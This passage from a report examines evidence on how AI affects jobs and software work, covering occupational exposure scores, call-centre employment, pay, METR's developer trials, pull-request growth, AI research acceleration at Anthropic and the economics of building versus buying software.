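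Evidence from other countries mostly supports a link between higher exposure and weaker employment. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar harm to hiring among young, exposed workers in the United States and the United Kingdom since 2022. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) reports that most of the fall in youth employment in South Korea since 2022 has been in highly exposed industries, many of which added workers in their fifties. It also reports that in Canada, the gap in job-finding rates between exposed and unexposed work has widened, while people leave both at similar rates. All of these countries went through the same pandemic and a similar rise in interest rates, so these findings are less independent than they look.

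### Scores that change with the technology

The main payroll and benefit-claims results rely on 2023 ratings that stay fixed while AI improves, so Dominski and Lee (2025) built an index that changes with AI's capabilities. As Lund and colleagues describe it, current AI models rate each occupation's exposure at five stages of capability, from narrow machine learning to AI agents, and the researchers link these ratings to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. Between the months around the end of 2022 and those around the end of 2024, ten points more exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points, 0.31 fewer hours a week in the main job, and a fall of 0.93 points in the share working full time.

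Lund and colleagues count this among the first evidence that exposure predicts what happens to workers. The direction is plausible, but the employment figure is hard to believe as a general rule. By this estimate, two occupations 30 points apart in exposure should have differed by 17 to 26 points in employment growth after two years. In the payroll data, the most exposed fifth of occupations, across all ages, lagged the average by about two points after three and a half years. The survey is also unreliable for small groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got mostly noise when they used it to compare workers by age and occupation. The estimate also compares two dates on either side of a sharp rise in interest rates, so it has the same timing problem as any other study of the period.

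An index that rises with AI's abilities is still better than a fixed one for studying when AI affects jobs. If an occupation's exposure rises from 20% to 50% as agents improve, researchers can check whether hiring fell when the index rose, rather than only whether exposed jobs did worse. That test would need exposure measured at many dates, and Dominski and Lee's comparison has two.

### Pay

Exposure predicts changes in pay even less well than changes in employment. In the ADP records, base pay has barely diverged between more and less exposed jobs since 2022, at any age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at people who stayed with one employer, to check that the fall in junior hiring wasn't distorting the average. These workers' real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young workers showed no obvious relation to exposure. Base pay excludes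 bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid, exposed jobs, so the data would miss any cuts to them.

Danish research compares people who use AI with people who don't. Humlum and Vestergaard, who used the 2023 ratings to choose which occupations to follow, linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and found little effect on pay or hours. Frank and colleagues report that a second wave of the Danish data gave the same result with far more users. Where employers supported chatbots, nearly everyone used them, and earnings had not measurably changed. Users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT, so a simple comparison of the two groups in 2025 would have wrongly attributed this gap to AI. Frank and colleagues also cite an American study that found slightly higher wages and no fall in employment or job openings in the occupations that use AI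 more.

These findings are compatible with the payroll evidence on hiring, because the Danish comparison covers people who have jobs and leaves out those whom no firm hired. They are evidence against the idea that a high score means falling wages for people already in an occupation.

In theory, a plain count of exposed tasks might also fail to predict changes in pay because the effect depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson argue that automating a job's simple tasks raises pay, while automating its expert tasks lowers it. If AI is doing some of each in highly exposed occupations, the two effects would roughly cancel out in average pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, and another is that employers are slow to change wages. A score that recorded whether the exposed tasks were the hard ones could distinguish between these explanations.

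### Call centres

The older exposure scores disagreed about call centres, which should be an easy case for both exposure scores and time horizons. The work is mostly talking and typing, and most of it comes in tasks of a few minutes, a length that the best models' 50% horizon had reached by 2023. Epoch AI's comparison shows that Felten and colleagues rated customer support as highly exposed, as Eloundou and colleagues did later, while Webb's patent-based score was in the middle and the questionnaire-based score of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock was generally lower.

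Call-centre job losses have been modest. Revelio Labs puts global call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics happens to project the same percentage fall for American customer service representatives over the whole decade to 2035. Lorica cites estimates that call-centre employment in several countries is well below its historical trend. If employment was growing before the peak, comparing it with the trend gives a larger shortfall than comparing it with the peak. For example, if the industry had been growing by 3% a year and had continued to do so, its workforce would have been about 8.5% larger than at the peak by autumn 2026, and the actual workforce would be 13% below that level.

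A change in headcount doesn't show how much work AI took over, even alongside an exposure score, because the amount of work may also have changed. An early field study of customer support, summarised by Epoch AI, found that an AI assistant raised agents' productivity by 14%. At that rate, the same work needs 12% fewer people. If every centre in the world had made that gain, a workforce only 5.3% smaller would mean that people were handling about 8% more contacts. If the number of contacts had not changed, the number of staff per contact would have fallen by only 5.3%.

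The ranking has so far been wrong about the Philippines. A score based on American task descriptions would have put the country, which relies heavily on outsourcing, among those most at risk. But Philippine outsourcing firms, with much the same tasks, were still adding workers in 2025, perhaps partly because AI makes it easier to move calls abroad. That could change if AI agents come to handle whole calls instead of helping the people who take them, because moving the work abroad would then save less money.

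In the United States, exposure is also a poor guide to which office jobs will shrink. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) compared a task-based exposure measure with the government's employment projections for 2023 to 2033. The government expects employment to fall among customer service representatives, payroll clerks and data entry workers, but to grow among accountants, engineers and information security analysts, who are also exposed. The Oxford workshop had marked accountants as fully automatable in 2013. The projections may prove wrong, but the government's forecasters evidently think that exposure alone doesn't determine whether an occupation grows or shrinks.

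### What a score adds to education and pay

Anyone who knows which jobs need a degree and which pay well can guess most exposure rankings, so a score is useful to the extent that it improves on that guess. Frank, Ahn and Moro found that adding all the scores to a model with skills, state and year improved its predictions of average wages by only about 8%, but improved its predictions of how many people work in each occupation by much more.

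In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment generally declined in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, with only small differences between the more and less exposed. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, the least exposed occupations grew and the most exposed shrank, and this split extended to workers as old as 30. So the exposure score seems to add the most information for jobs that few graduates hold, such as clerk and customer service representative. For graduate jobs, it adds little to what education level already predicts. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%, so no statistical method can show from these data what happens to graduate jobs that AI barely affects.

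A score that ranks occupations correctly can still give the wrong number of lost jobs, because a ranking leaves out the size of the effect. The payroll sample and the Census survey both show young workers in the most exposed jobs falling behind those in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, but the gap was 13 points in one and 2 in the other. A government planning retraining for young clerks would need about six times as many places under the larger estimate, though the exposure score would be the same. Frey and Osborne's forecast had a similar flaw, since the occupations they called high-risk grew more slowly than the rest but still added jobs.

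The 2023 scores also don't predict when employment will change or by how much. They have stayed the same since publication, while the shortfall among young workers grew from nothing in November 2022 to 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. In 2023, the scores alone could not have shown whether a gap of that size would take three years or fifteen to develop, or whether it would stop at 5%. They also can't show whether AI is the cause. Exposed jobs should recover as interest rates fall if they fell behind mainly because rates rose, but should fall further behind as models improve if the reason is that firms now give junior work to AI.

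## Time horizons and changes in software work

METR builds its time horizons mostly from software tasks, so as horizons lengthen, software work should change before other work does. Developers might spend fewer hours on each piece of work, firms might produce more software, or firms might employ fewer developers. Researchers have measured hours and output several times since early 2025, but there is less evidence on jobs, and it is harder to date.

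### METR's trials of experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, averaging about two hours each, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

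The developers' slowdown with AI does not necessarily contradict the best models' 50% horizon of one to two hours at the time, because METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take newcomers. For people who know the code as well as these developers did, a one-hour horizon corresponds to only about 3 to 12 minutes of work. Explaining such a small job to an AI and checking the result can take longer than doing it without AI.

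METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than these estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

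AI tools had become too popular for METR's experiment to work. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

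Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks, on which it saves 90%. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 42. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of METR's trial, the measured saving is 5%. So the trial tends to miss the tasks on which a long time horizon should help most. Some developers also ran several agents at once and could not tell how long any one task had taken.

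In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR said newer models materially speed up developers and called this type of trial unreliable. METR's later pilot compared people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6 and gave everyone the same task, so participants couldn't hold back awkward tasks. But both groups had AI, so the pilot can't show how much faster they were than people working without it.

### Twice as many pull requests

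*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. They worked only about one more day a month, so each pull request took roughly half as much of their time. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

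AI's share of the doubling is less certain. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached 1.46 times its earlier level as the developer used AI more. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused some of that too, through better models or automated code review, so He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

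Even the lower figure depends on which developers chose to use AI heavily, since productive developers may use it more. Two other statistical methods give average gains of only 14% and 18% from starting to use AI, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests grew faster, so the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Review changed much more. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%.

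In terms of the delegation rule, the company lowered its checking cost partly by checking less. The steady reversal rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it would not reflect slower damage, such as code that gradually becomes harder to change.

### Code, releases and use

Merged code may still need much more work before it becomes a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.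 In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the shortfall to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other, and a value well below 1 means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. A simplified version of the standard formula shows how strong the limit is:

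releases = [a × code⁻³ + (1 − a) × other work⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Both inputs start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and the other work stays at 1, releases rise by 30% when a is about 0.57. With the same a, an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by only 33%. Doubling releases would require at least 50% more of the other work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and approving it. AI could supply some of that work. An article from MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, likewise says that the gains depend on whether AI also eases the later steps.

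GitHub releases are an incomplete measure of software output, because firms may never publish the tools they build for their own staff. But if people use no more software than before, the extra code has not yet done much to reduce the labour needed for each unit of software that customers want.

### Output compared with the horizon

| Period | 50% horizon of the best public models | Change in developers' work |
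|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 1 to 2 hours | METR's first trial: tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| Late 2025 | 3.6 to 5.3 hours | METR's second trial: tasks took 4% to 18% less time, with no clear effect |
| April 2026 | About 12 hours | He and colleagues: 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 |

Pull requests per developer at the company that He and colleagues studied grew much less than the time horizon did. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the horizon of the best model of December 2024 at 40 minutes. The rise to 12 hours by February 2026 is 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling came with about 19% more pull requests per developer, or about 10% if AI's effect was only 1.46-fold. These rates describe one company between two dates, so they are too weak to forecast from, but they show that output need not grow in proportion to the horizon.

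He and colleagues also tested the effect of new models more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with a horizon of about two hours), Opus 4.5 (more than five) and Opus 4.6 (about 12) were all released during their study. If a longer horizon makes a developer more productive, people using AI should have pulled further ahead of colleagues without it after each release, but they did not after any of the three. However, only 36 developers still worked without AI after Opus 4.6 came out, so the comparison is imprecise, and the company's records don't show who used which model. The rise that reached everyone in early 2026 came soon after the two Opus releases, so better models may well have caused part of it.

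Gains from the same tools also differed between projects, which a single time horizon for each model can't capture. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the gain in older ones could be due to chance. The weak result in older code fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects that they knew well.

Autonomous agents should benefit most from a long time horizon, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that these agents added about 17% to commits on top of interactive agents, which had added about 70% on top of autocomplete. Autonomous agents were the newest of the three tools, so their effect may have grown since the paper came out in May 2026.

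### AI research at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that long horizons change real work comes from companies that make the models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled researchers' output, if each line of code is as good and concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the gap between commits and releases is also a reason for caution.

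Epoch AI measured code at OpenAI in human time, the unit METR uses. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes were estimated at more than 24 hours of work.

A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities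 Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that much of the case for an acceleration rests on models that Anthropic has not released. From the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate.

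Outsiders can't check the most important steps because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for the 80%. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These arrangements make the estimate more credible than a company's own claim, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

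If the estimate is right, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour has grown, labour must rise ninefold, the square of the speed-up. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

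Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times. These reports are weak evidence, because developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with more productive researchers has every reason to give them more computing power for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a similar model:

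progress in methods = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If R&D compute is unchanged, labour must rise 7.4-fold for methods to improve three times as fast. If R&D compute doubles, labour needs to rise only 4.2-fold. Taking the extra compute into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the compute used for experiments is separate. Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit, since Anthropic may have bought the extra compute because AI made its researchers more productive.

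None of this is yet evidence that AI is replacing workers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Cotra's calculation assumes that the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. An AI company can use almost any amount of extra research, so it has little reason to cut staff when each person gets more done. A firm whose customers want a fixed amount of software has more reason to cut staff.

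### Developers' jobs

The company that doubled its pull requests per developer also increased its total pull requests 3.1-fold, which implies that about 1.5 times as many people were submitting code. Some of them were managers who had written little code before AI made it easier, so the number of full-time developers may have grown by less.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak by July 2025, with no such fall among older developers. The pattern is similar for young workers across all exposed jobs, and the same rival explanations apply at least as strongly to software.

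METR's horizon trend would not have predicted when the fall began. The best model's horizon was only a few minutes in the spring of 2023, and the fall was well under way before any model reached an hour. When the fall had reached nearly 20%, METR had just found that AI was slowing experienced developers down. Early chatbots may have replaced some junior work without a long horizon, if that work included enough short, well-specified tasks. Otherwise, much of the early fall had other causes.

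The evidence on output gives firms only a modest reason to prefer senior developers. He and colleagues found that starting to use AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the next rank up, but the differences between ranks could be due to chance. The study covered only the company's existing engineers, not its hiring decisions.

### From a horizon to a market forecast

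Job advertisements also show weaker demand for junior developers, according to research that Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) cite in *The Customer Is the Builder*. Their own paper is about a larger possible change. They ask whether organisations will use coding agents to build the software that they now buy, which would threaten the companies that sell it and the people who work there. They compare two costs:

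cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

cost of building = writing + checking + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failures

A customer has a credible reason to build a software tool when building costs less than buying, after allowing for factors like convenience and trust. Suppose a tool costs $20,000 to buy over three years. Building it costs $12,000 for writing the code, $3,000 for checking it and $8,000 for everything else, a total of $23,000, so the customer buys. If better agents cut the cost of writing to $3,000, building costs $14,000 and the customer builds. But if the new tool then needs $7,000 more maintenance than expected, building costs $21,000 and buying would have been cheaper.

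The time horizon matters to this argument because it bears on the cost of writing software. Malo and colleagues calculate that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, in line with METR's own figure. They project the trend forward and describe the result as an extrapolation, not a forecast of customers switching. A forecast would require assuming that the trend continues, that success on half of METR's tasks carries over to tools a business relies on, and that writing the software is the main obstacle. The paper leaves open whether better agents reduce the costs of checking, maintenance and failure, which could easily decide whether customers switch. It also limits its argument to customers who know their own work well enough to say what they need and judge the result.

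So far, software creation has changed much faster than software purchasing. The researchers identified 575 possible open-source alternatives to selected commercial products, though some of the matches lack independent validation. One project produced 12 applications in 12 days, all early versions of unproven reliability. Meanwhile, purchased software has gained a larger share of US investment, and installations of the commercial products tracked in the paper have grown. The main sign of a shift in buying is a survey of organisations by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, in which 32% of respondents said they had passed up at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents. The survey does not show how much money was involved or how well the replacements work.

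Malo and colleagues use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, to show how fast people can stop using a service. The number of new questions a month has fallen 99.1% from its 2022 level, although the decline began years before ChatGPT. Paid software will probably lose customers more slowly because a company that drops a product, unlike someone who stops using Stack Overflow, has to move its data and maintain the replacement.

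Even a large shift from buying software to building it might not reduce human work. Suppose that a software company employs 20 developers, who work 2,000 hours a year each, to serve 1,000 customers. If every customer instead builds its own version and spends 40 hours a year maintaining it, the total is still 40,000 hours. The 20 developers lose their jobs, but the work passes to the customers' staff, few of whom a labour survey would count as developers. Total work would fall only if customers averaged less than 40 hours a year.

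None of these studies tests whether time horizons predict substitution across occupations. Researchers could use the task durations that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated to calculate the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks within the time horizon at successive dates, then check whether hiring weakened as that share grew. This relationship might well not hold outside software, given how little task length mattered in the MIT survey.

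Better data from software firms would make it easier to compare time horizons with changes in software work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track their number of researchers, how the researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as computing, instead of pay. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, Claude Code's share of the combined cost of the two rose from about 0.3% to 5%. If a company were replacing developers with AI, that share would rise while its headcount fell and its output held steady, and researchers could compare the date of the change with the time horizon at that point.
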